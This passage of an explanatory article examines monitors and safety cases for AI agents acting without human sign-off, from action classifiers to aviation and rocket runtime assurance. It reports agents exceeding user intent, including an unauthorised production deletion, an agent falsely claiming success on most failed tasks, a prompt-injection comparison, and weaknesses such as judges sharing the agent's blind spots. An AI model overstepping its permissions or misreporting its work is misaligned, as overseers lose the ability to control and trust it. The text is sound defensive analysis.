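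| Refusals that stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Harmless actions refused | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Overstepping actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The error rates don't show which product is better, because the companies used different test cases. OpenAI also counted an action as harmless if a user had approved it. Since people approve many dangerous commands, some of the 0.9% may have been correct refusals.

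The other main difference is whether the reviewer sees command outputs. They could help a reviewer notice that a supposed test database is live, but they could also expose the reviewer to planted instructions. OpenAI's reviewer can look up missing facts itself but rarely does, according to *Auto-review*. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

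Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of the 720 attacks worked on the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, 0.09% worked on the Claude models and 19.03% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap came from the agents rather than the reviewers. Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, and OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these results.

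OpenAI is more cautious about making Auto-review the default. *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, recommends that users start with manual approval for most tasks, and desktop users have to enable Auto-review in the settings. Internally, OpenAI (2026) combines Auto-review with fixed rules for commands, a list of permitted network destinations and detailed logs. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

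The value of either reviewer also depends on how often the agent proposes harmful actions, which varies by model. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it still did so rarely. In OpenAI's tests, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, according to the company's safety overview.

### Alarms based on the agent's behavior

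Another kind of monitor looks for signs that a whole run is going wrong. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of them but claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports gave little warning.

CURA, their monitor, measures signs of trouble at every step, such as unusual screen changes, long outputs and phrases like "going in circles" in the agent's written reasoning. It combines them into a score *S*, which is higher when the step looks less like one from a successful run. It then keeps a running total:

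*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5).

The total grows during a series of odd steps and shrinks when the agent behaves normally. In the main test, the alarm went off when the total reached 16.97, which would take 17 steps if every step scored 1.5.

The researchers chose the threshold using successful runs only. The method gives 95% confidence that no more than 10% of successful runs will set off an alarm, if future runs resemble those used for calibration. This guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm detects. In the test, CURA detected 42.3% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 6.6%. Half of these alarms came at least 31 steps before the end of the run.

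CURA is poorly suited to sudden harm. A request like the PocketOS deletion would have to score more than 17 by itself to set off the alarm. CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks involving several applications but none in the document and media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. When the researchers replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, the false alarm rate tripled, so the threshold needs to be recalibrated after such a change.

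The response to an alarm also affects how many tasks the agent completes. Stopping every run that triggered an alarm would have reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some of those runs would have succeeded. When Kumar and colleagues instead used a more sensitive alarm to bring in a stronger model, which could correct the agent or make it plan again, the share rose to 84.5%.

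### Panels of models

Several models might catch a mistake that one model would miss. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) had panels of two to seven models vote on proposed changes to cloud systems, with larger panels for riskier changes. The models came from different families and had different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Some roles could veto a change.

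| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel from several families | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of copies of one small, fast model was no better at stopping unsafe changes than an agent that checked its own work. The mixed panel included larger models, so the comparison between the two panels isn't quite fair. The 0.3% figure comes from scenarios that the researchers built from templates, and real changes could be harder to judge. The panel's median decision time was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

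He and Yu also simulated what would happen if the models' mistakes coincided more often. Unsafe approvals by the mixed panel rose from 0.1% with unrelated mistakes to 8.4% with perfectly correlated ones.

### When the agent and the judge share a mistake

Correlated mistakes between an agent and the model that judges it are especially damaging. An agent that is trying to help will mostly avoid actions it recognizes as harmful, so the harmful actions it does propose are ones it misjudged. A judge with similar training may misjudge them for the same reason.

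Suppose that, of all the harmful actions an agent might consider, the agent fails to recognize a share *a* and the judge a share *q*. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the judge's miss rate on the actions that the agent actually proposes is

*q* + ρ√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)/*a*).

With *a* = 1%, *q* = 10% and no correlation between the agent's errors and the judge's, the judge misses 10% of the dangerous actions the agent proposes. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that miss rate to about 40%. A test using dangerous commands written by people could still show 10%, because the agent's blind spots didn't affect which commands were chosen. Anthropic's 89% detection rate comes from commands that researchers planted, so the smaller set of actions that Claude itself proposed may be a better guide to this problem.

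Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own models as both agent and judge by default. Withholding the agent's explanations from the judge prevents the agent from passing on its reasoning, but it can't remove a misconception that both models learned in training. He and Yu's results suggest that using a judge from another company might help, although models from different companies can also learn the same errors from similar data.

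Watching the agent's behavior doesn't solve this either. In one of Kumar and colleagues' cases, the agent edited a document according to a plan based on wrong assumptions about style. It showed no sign of difficulty, so the run looked like a successful one.

### What a classifier lacks compared with Simplex

An agent with a classifier has the same general layout as a Simplex system, but its guarantees don't carry over.

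| Part of a Simplex system | Counterpart in a coding agent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | The agent | Nothing, since a Simplex system doesn't need to trust this part either |
| Safe set | A list of forbidden kinds of action | A definition of the states from which recovery is possible |
| Decision module | The classifier | Proof that it never allows a step beyond recovery |
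| Backup controller | A refusal, then another attempt by the agent, then a person | Proof that the system stays safe after a refusal |

A list of forbidden actions is a poor substitute for a safe set, because whether an action is safe depends on the state in which it is taken. Deleting a table, for example, is recoverable if a tested backup exists. He and Yu's system comes closer to a safe set, since each proposal includes conditions that must still hold after the action, such as that at least one backup volume exists.

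The decision module in a Simplex system uses a model of the vehicle that engineers can test against the real vehicle. But a classifier has to infer a command's effects from the conversation, and its measured error rates are averages that don't guarantee anything about the next action. The fallback is also weaker than in Simplex, because when the agent tries another approach after a refusal, the new proposal comes from the same untrusted controller.

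### Stopping halfway through a database migration

Refusing an action is a safe fallback only if the system can safely stay as it is. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to rename a column in its live customer database from "phone" to "contact_phone," and then to install a new version of the shop's software that uses the new name. The user explicitly approves the renaming but forgets to mention the installation. Under Anthropic's current rules, the work could go like this:

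1. The classifier allows the agent to rename the column.
2. It refuses the installation, because the default rules block software releases to live systems and the user approved only the renaming. The old software can't find the "phone" column, so customers can no longer check out.
3. The agent tries to change the name back. This is another migration on a live database, so the classifier may refuse that too.
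4. After a third refusal in a row, Claude Code asks the user. The shop stays broken until the user responds.

There may be nobody to ask during an unattended run. Anthropic's original design ended such a run after too many refusals. In the current version, the agent keeps working without running the refused action, but the shop stays down if the classifier keeps refusing the repair. A test that scored each decision separately could still count every refusal as correct. A technical fault could also leave the shop down, because Claude Code blocks an action when the classifier returns no decision.

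Black-Box Simplex avoids this kind of trap by always keeping a checked plan in reserve. The shop could similarly test the reversal on a copy of the database, then have the user approve the renaming, installation and reversal together before the agent starts. He and Yu's gate leaves the system unchanged when it rejects a proposal, which would be enough if a single proposal covered the whole job. A database transaction, which either completes a group of changes or cancels them all, would protect the database but not the software installed outside it.

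The shop could also order the steps so that the work can stop safely at any point. The agent would add the new column, set the database to keep both columns up to date, install the new software, and delete the old column last. If the classifier refused any of these steps, customers could still check out, and the worst result would be an extra column.

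## The safety case for acting without sign-off

Somebody still has to decide whether safeguards like these are good enough to let an agent act without approval. A safety case sets out the grounds for that decision in four parts:

- The *claim* states how rarely a particular harm will happen, and under what conditions.
- The *evidence* consists of test results, proofs and operating records.
- The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.
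- The *assumptions* are statements that the argument relies on without proving them.

A large safety case can contain smaller ones, as Littlewood and Rushby explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). For instance, a well-supported claim about a vehicle's brakes can serve as evidence in the case for the whole vehicle. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim has to be more specific than "the agent is safe".

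Suppose a company wants an AI agent to delete unused storage volumes from its test accounts without asking anyone. Before each deletion, a small program checks that a complete backup exists and is newer than the last change to the volume. The company claims that these deletions will permanently destroy data that somebody needs at most once in 50,000 deletions. Its case has five premises:

| Premise | Evidence the company could offer |
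|---|---|
| The company knows the hazards | Incident records and interviews with the people who own the data |
| The monitor detects each hazard in time | A proof that the backup check is correct, and tests of it |
| The fallback works | Trial restorations from the backups |
| The agent stays within its operating limits | Credentials that work only in the test accounts |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A comparison with a named alternative |

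### Objections to the five premises

People can list only the hazards they have thought of, and a list for PocketOS might well have left out an agent that finds a stray token and uses it. But the company doesn't have to foresee every cause if its monitor checks the outcome. The backup check works the same way whether the agent misread a label or followed a bad instruction, as long as every deletion has to pass through it. The check won't help with outcomes that nobody considered, such as a service that crashes when its volume disappears, but a daily limit on deletions would at least contain that damage.

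The second premise is hard to support if the monitor has to be as complicated as the system it watches. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) raises this problem for aircraft that use neural networks. A monitor that could tell whether anybody still needs a volume would require much of the agent's understanding. The company checks for a backup instead, which is simpler but also blocks the deletion of worthless volumes that nobody backed up. If no simple condition rules out the harm, the premise fails and the action should still require approval.

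Fallbacks tend to go unused until an emergency, so a broken one can go unnoticed for years. The company can check for this by restoring a random sample of backups every week.

Operating limits can also stop holding without anyone breaking a rule. For example, an engineer might put live customer data in a test account for convenience. Credentials that restrict the agent to test accounts don't prevent this, so the company needs a second check, such as an alarm when a test account starts to receive customer traffic.

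The people who write the safety case usually want the system to pass, and they can choose a comparison that makes it look good. They can reduce this bias by naming the comparison before collecting the data and showing the result against other plausible ones too. Even then, the company can't decide alone what risk is acceptable if its customers would bear the losses.

### How much testing can show

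Suppose the company restores 300 randomly chosen backups and every restoration works. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 300 successes and no failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of restorations fail. One failure in *n* trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

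The trials have to be independent and typical of real use. If an agent deletes 100 volumes in one session, and one misunderstanding at the start could affect every deletion, the session is closer to one trial than to 100.

Testing alone can't practically demonstrate very low failure rates. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and showing that a system meets it would take about three billion failure-free hours of testing, or 342,000 years. The target isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

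Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

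Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates had fallen as testers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. Even then, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and an assessor has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only 50%. A developer's good record adds limited evidence. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, an assessor who started with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding on the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

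Computers can now simulate far more operation than anyone could test in 1993. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the result depends on whether the simulation and the software that checks its output can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability that people can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can feasibly collect.

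The storage company's target of one loss in 50,000 deletions is much more modest, but showing that the system meets it would still take 150,000 deletions without a loss. At 1,000 deletions a month, that would take twelve and a half years. The company could show it sooner if it could combine separate evidence about the agent and the backup check.

### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Engineers hoped to use this in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write several programs from the same specification and the system follows the majority. Interest has revived because language models have made extra versions cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

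Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and the researchers ran every version on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

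Some of the students had made the same mistakes. For instance, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli write that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

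Two programs can fail on the same input even when their programmers share no misconception, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

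A test long enough to measure how often each program fails may be far too short to measure how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who took that as proof that the programs fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

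*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are also correlated, and substantially more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs drawn from 15 models judged the same statements, and both models in a pair wrongly accepted 13.3% of the false ones. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers cut this to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

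A second check can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that using different designs can improve reliability considerably on average, but that nobody can say by how much for a particular system without knowing how strongly their failures are linked.

### A bound that does multiply

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. The system must have two channels, either of which can keep it safe by itself. Channel A is complex, while channel B is simple enough to be *possibly perfect*. A perfect channel will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs.

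Their model was the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either one can shut down the reactor.

Let *p*_A be the chance that A fails when the system needs it, and *p*_B the chance that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

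P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= *p*_A × *p*_B.

The last step is valid because B's imperfection is a permanent property of its design and doesn't depend on the input. Once *p*_A is known, learning that B has a fault therefore doesn't change the chance that A will fail on a given input. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

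In the storage example, A is the agent and B is the backup check. If the agent picks a needed volume once in 1,000 deletions, and there is a 1% chance that the check contains any relevant fault, then

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵,

so the company would permanently lose needed data at most once in 100,000 deletions. The 1% doesn't mean that the check fails 1% of the time. It expresses how much doubt remains about whether the check can ever fail.

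In practice, nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked, a problem that Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, take up. If the agent makes a surprising mistake, for example, the assessor may start to wonder whether the company understood the task when it designed the check. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability *C* that a shared cause defeats both channels:

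P(system fails) ≤ *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C* in a well-designed system. The total is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000, which is what the company claims. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵, because *C* would stay the same. So past a certain point, the company gains more from looking for shared causes than from improving either channel.

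The company can instead "multiply the claims and add the doubts." If it is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻², it can be at least 85% confident that their product is below 10⁻⁵. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating confidence formally in this way because a safety claim is rarely certain.

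An action classifier can't replace channel B. Its developers have already seen it miss harmful actions, so the chance that it is imperfect is 100%, and the bound is just *p*_A. A classifier can still prevent a lot of harm, but the company has to measure how often it misses this particular agent's mistakes.

### Needless interventions and shared mistakes

A monitor that can override a system can also do so when nothing is wrong. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 hours, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. Missed failures then happen at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Suppose there is also one chance in 1,000 that the monitor has a fault that makes it intervene needlessly once in 1,000 hours. Needless interventions then happen 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ times per hour, at least ten times as often as missed failures. They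 do more damage overall if each one is more than a tenth as harmful as a missed failure.

A milder response reduces that damage. Cofer describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centerline. The monitors could order the aircraft to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft made fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

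A monitor can also cause harm while doing exactly what its designers specified. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received data showing the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered that impossible, so the monitor treated the data as a sign of an electronic fault and triggered a reset. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast. A proof that the monitor followed its specification would not have revealed the problem.

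In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that moved the fuel kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system used its output only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy, which is the kind of error that belongs to *C* in the formula.

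They recommend taking the monitor's rule from the safety case, not from the requirements of the software it checks. A rule about how fuel should be distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier in the A340's flight. The storage company should look for anything that its agent and its backup check both rely on. If both use an inventory that omits a volume's second disk, the agent may delete both disks after the check has confirmed a backup of only one.

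### What can show that a monitor is correct

Researchers at NASA have worked out what a proof about a Simplex system has to establish. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a computer program to check the general argument, then applied it to drones. An engineer has to prove three things:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the backup controller can take over.
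2. From any safe state, the system stays safe while the untrusted controller runs under the monitor. Whenever the monitor's condition stops holding, the backup can still take over.
3. From any state in which the backup can take over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The untrusted controller can remain a black box as long as its effects stay within known limits, such as a top speed. The second proof must also account for the time between the monitor's checks.

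One example is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular area. An untrusted controller flies it in an inner zone. If the drone enters the ring around that zone, the backup controller turns it toward the center and flies it back. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. If the drone flies at 20 meters per second, turns within a radius of 50 meters and is checked every half second, the ring must be at least 10 + 100 = 110 meters wide. In another example, one drone follows another at a safe distance. The attempt to prove this safe showed that the designers had to limit the time between checks.

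A proof of this kind applies to a mathematical model. The circling drone's model leaves out altitude, and the result depends on the assumed turn rate and top speed. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that proofs can contain mistakes, and that if a proof is invalid, the true failure rate could be very low or very high. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

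The safety case for a monitor therefore needs several kinds of evidence. A proof can cover the monitor's logic, and further analysis can show that the running code matches it. Engineers also have to test the sensors and check the specification against real incidents. They should also test the monitor with a controller that performs badly. In the Collins demonstration, engineers deliberately ran a network trained only on morning images in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

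Littlewood and Rushby think evidence of this kind could justify a probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ that the channel is imperfect, though they admit that people have little experience estimating it. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes estimating it from the operating records of earlier, similar systems. A single relevant failure in testing invalidates the claim, and the developers have to replace the channel and start again.

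### Two standards

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to keep an aircraft safe when it contains a function too complex to verify in the usual way. The 2017 edition covered the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. The standard requires a runtime assurance design in which a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions constrain the complex function. The developer must provide assurance for these protective parts and show that they detect and respond to problems early enough to keep the aircraft within its safety limits. Cofer explains that the standard's developers hoped regulators would then let a manufacturer change the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft.

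UL 4600 is a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Its third edition, published in 2023, added material on trucks. The standard requires a safety case that covers the whole product throughout its life, including maintenance and updates, and an independent assessment of that case. Long lists of hazards and common errors prompt the developer to address each topic or explain why it doesn't apply. The developer also has to define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show when a claim in the case has stopped being true. For example, if the case claims that a test account carries no customer traffic, an alarm for such traffic would be an indicator.

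UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design, a number of test miles or an acceptable level of risk. A developer could use an F3269-style design to support a UL 4600 case, but would still have to justify the remaining risk.

### Safe compared with what?

Whether the storage agent's remaining risk looks acceptable depends on the alternative. Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 deletions and 1 in 1,000 of those volumes is still needed. Permanently losing a needed volume costs $50,000, a review costs $1, and deleting an unused volume saves $20 after the cost of its backup. The reviewers in the table work without a backup check, and one refuses 13.6% of harmful requests, the same rate as Anthropic's testers.

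| Arrangement | Needed volumes lost for good | Cost of losses, reviews and unused storage |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer approves each deletion | 0 | $100,000 |
| A reviewer with 13.6% detection approves each deletion | About 86 | About $4.4 million |
| Nobody deletes anything | 0 | About $2 million |
| The agent acts without sign-off, with the backup check | 2 or fewer on average | $100,000 or less |

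The agent does worse than *perfect review* on safety and about equally well on cost. Perfect review is useful as a goal, but nobody can actually choose it. If the company rejects the agent for falling short of perfection, it could be left with the reviewer who loses 86 volumes.

If the agent would replace human review, the fairest comparison is with that review as people actually perform it. But overworking reviewers would make any agent look good by this standard, so the company should also compare the agent with the best review it could realistically provide. It should consider keeping the reviewer alongside the backup check, too. At a 13.6% detection rate, the reviewer would then prevent at most $13,600 of permanent losses, at a cost of $100,000.

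*No action at all* is the right comparison when the task is optional. Here, doing nothing is safer but costs about $2 million in storage. In other cases it is the most dangerous choice, as it was for the unconscious F-16 pilot. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where humans are known to be quite prone to failure. A moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk, partly because it could operate where a human surgeon can't.

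The table leaves out temporary losses. The agent would still delete about 100 needed volumes that staff would have to restore. At $1,000 each, that would add about $100,000, which wouldn't change the comparison with the weak reviewer but would make perfect review clearly cheaper. Average losses also don't show how many mistakes can happen at once. Reviewers tend to make mistakes one at a time, but an agent with a misconception can delete hundreds of volumes in a minute, so the company should limit the agent's speed even if its average record is better.

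### Earning permission in stages

The company doesn't have to make the whole decision at once. It can let the agent do a little, learn from the results and then allow more:

1. The agent proposes deletions, people approve each one, and auditors later check a sample carefully.
2. The agent hides volumes without approval, and anyone can bring them back for 30 days.
3. The agent deletes volumes permanently in the test accounts, subject to the backup check and a daily limit.
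4. The company raises the limit or adds more accounts.

Each stage limits the harm from a mistake and produces evidence for the next. If auditors examine 3,000 independent proposals and find that none involved a needed volume, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below one in 1,000, the value of *p*_A in the company's case.

The company has to count bad proposals as well as losses. If a reviewer or the backup check stopped a bad deletion, nothing was lost, but the agent still made an error. The auditors also need to be more careful than ordinary reviewers, or the record will leave out the errors the reviewers missed.

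Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why the steps should be small. After 3,000 deletions without an error, an assessor with no other information should expect a 91% chance that the next 300 will also be error-free, a 50% chance for the next 3,000, and a 9% chance for the next 30,000. These figures apply only if the work stays the same. An agent's record in test accounts is weak evidence of its judgment in accounts full of customer records, so it should return to an earlier stage when it starts on a new type of account.

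Staging doesn't remove the need to accept some risk before the evidence is complete. Littlewood and Strigini suggest setting a less strict requirement early in a system's life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

An update to the model can undo much of this progress. Even a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except by running the repaired program for a long time. Replacing a language model can change the system's behavior on every task. The cautious course is to treat the new version as a new channel A with no track record.

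The evidence about the backup check still applies, because the check hasn't changed. But with no evidence about the agent, *p*_A could be as high as 1, and the bound on permanent losses rises from one in 50,000 to about one in 100. The company can replace some of the missing evidence by giving the new model the situations from the 3,000 audited proposals and examining its choices. This takes hours instead of months, but it won't reveal mistakes in situations the old model never encountered. Those situations also stop being a fair test if the company keeps adjusting the agent until it passes.

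A monitor that guarantees safety whatever the untrusted controller does would avoid most of this work, which is the hope behind F3269. But the company has to make sure that the guarantee doesn't depend on the old model. In Nesti and colleagues' wheeled robot, for example, the side zones depended on the neural network's low speed. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the specifications and the assumptions about each component, and revising them when the model, its training data or its operating conditions change.

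Frequent model updates may prevent the company from finishing the process. At 1,000 deletions a month, it needs three months to collect 3,000 new proposals. If its supplier replaces the model every two months, no version will be in live use long enough to collect them. The company will then have to keep an older model for longer, rely more on replayed cases, or make the backup check strong enough to support nearly the whole claim.

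## Where machines already act without sign-off

The storage company is invented, but real organizations have faced the same decision. American launch sites let rockets trigger their own destruction, brokers' computers send stock orders that no person has approved, and Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions without a doctor. In each case people keep control, but they have moved, or plan to move, from approving single actions to approving the rules and software behind them.

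### Rockets that can destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course can fall on people, so launch sites need a way to destroy it in flight. For decades, an officer on the ground did this, managing by exception and intervening only when something went wrong. At Cape Canaveral, the job took a whole room of staff, where someone would "turn a key and destroy the rocket," as Colonel Pat Youngson, the launch unit's chief of safety, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*.

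According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, the officer had only about 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. The article promotes a supplier of the replacement equipment, which is a reason to stress how hard the job was. Still, a rocket moving at 2 kilometers per second covers 5 kilometers in 2.5 seconds.

The replacement is the Autonomous Flight Safety System, a runtime monitor on the rocket itself. Safety analysts write the rules for a mission before launch. During the flight, redundant processors check data from satellite navigation and motion sensors against those rules (Patrick Space Force Base, *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*). If the rocket becomes an unacceptable danger to people or property, the system can destroy it. A monitor is well suited to judging this danger because the judgment depends on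 measurable quantities such as position and speed, not on anyone's intentions.

The system first flew in shadow mode on several launches while the older method remained in charge. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* reports that it became the primary means of destruction on a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. Shadow flights collect evidence safely, but they mainly test for false alarms, since most rockets stay on course and give the system nothing to detect. Even for false alarms, ten flights without one would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 26% of flights would have one. The rest of the safety case has to come from analysis and from simulated flights that go wrong.

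If the automated system on board failed, nobody could step in. According to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety*, ground transmitters can't destroy a rocket that uses the system, and the flight control officer is no longer responsible for doing so. Redundant processors wouldn't help if the analysts had drawn a boundary in the wrong place.

The Federal Aviation Administration has approved such systems for rockets from SpaceX, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit, according to Defense Daily, and a 2019 plan called for all launches from Space Force sites to be autonomous by October 2025. The Space Force later made an exception for existing test programs, which can use the sites' human-commanded equipment until October 1, 2030. After that, Defense Daily reports, programs that still need such equipment will have to supply their own. Adoption shows that the authorities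 trust the system, but we can't infer its error rate from its adoption, because it also saves them money and lets them launch more often.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including blood pressure medicines, antidepressants and birth control. State and federal law don't technically allow this. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

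The procedure appears in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
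3. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system sends it to the pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor.

The AI can't start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. A referral is a safe fallback as long as the doctor responds before the patient runs out of medicine.

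Doctronic is supposed to earn its independence in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterward |

If doctors found no harmful renewals among 250 independent cases, the 3/*n* rule would give 95% confidence that the average rate across all the drugs was below 1.2%. But a group of drugs that made up a tenth of the cases would have only 25, so its rate could still be as high as 11%. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a stricter version of the plan, in which doctors review 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, which would largely solve this problem.

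In Phase Three, a doctor would see at most one in ten harmful renewals, possibly after the patient had started taking the medicine. Sampling at that rate can reveal a repeated mistake, but it does little to protect the individual patient. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation, but that model would have the same weaknesses as any AI judge.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months as percentages. Per 1,000 requests, they come to roughly this:

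| The AI's decision | The reviewing doctor's opinion | Requests |
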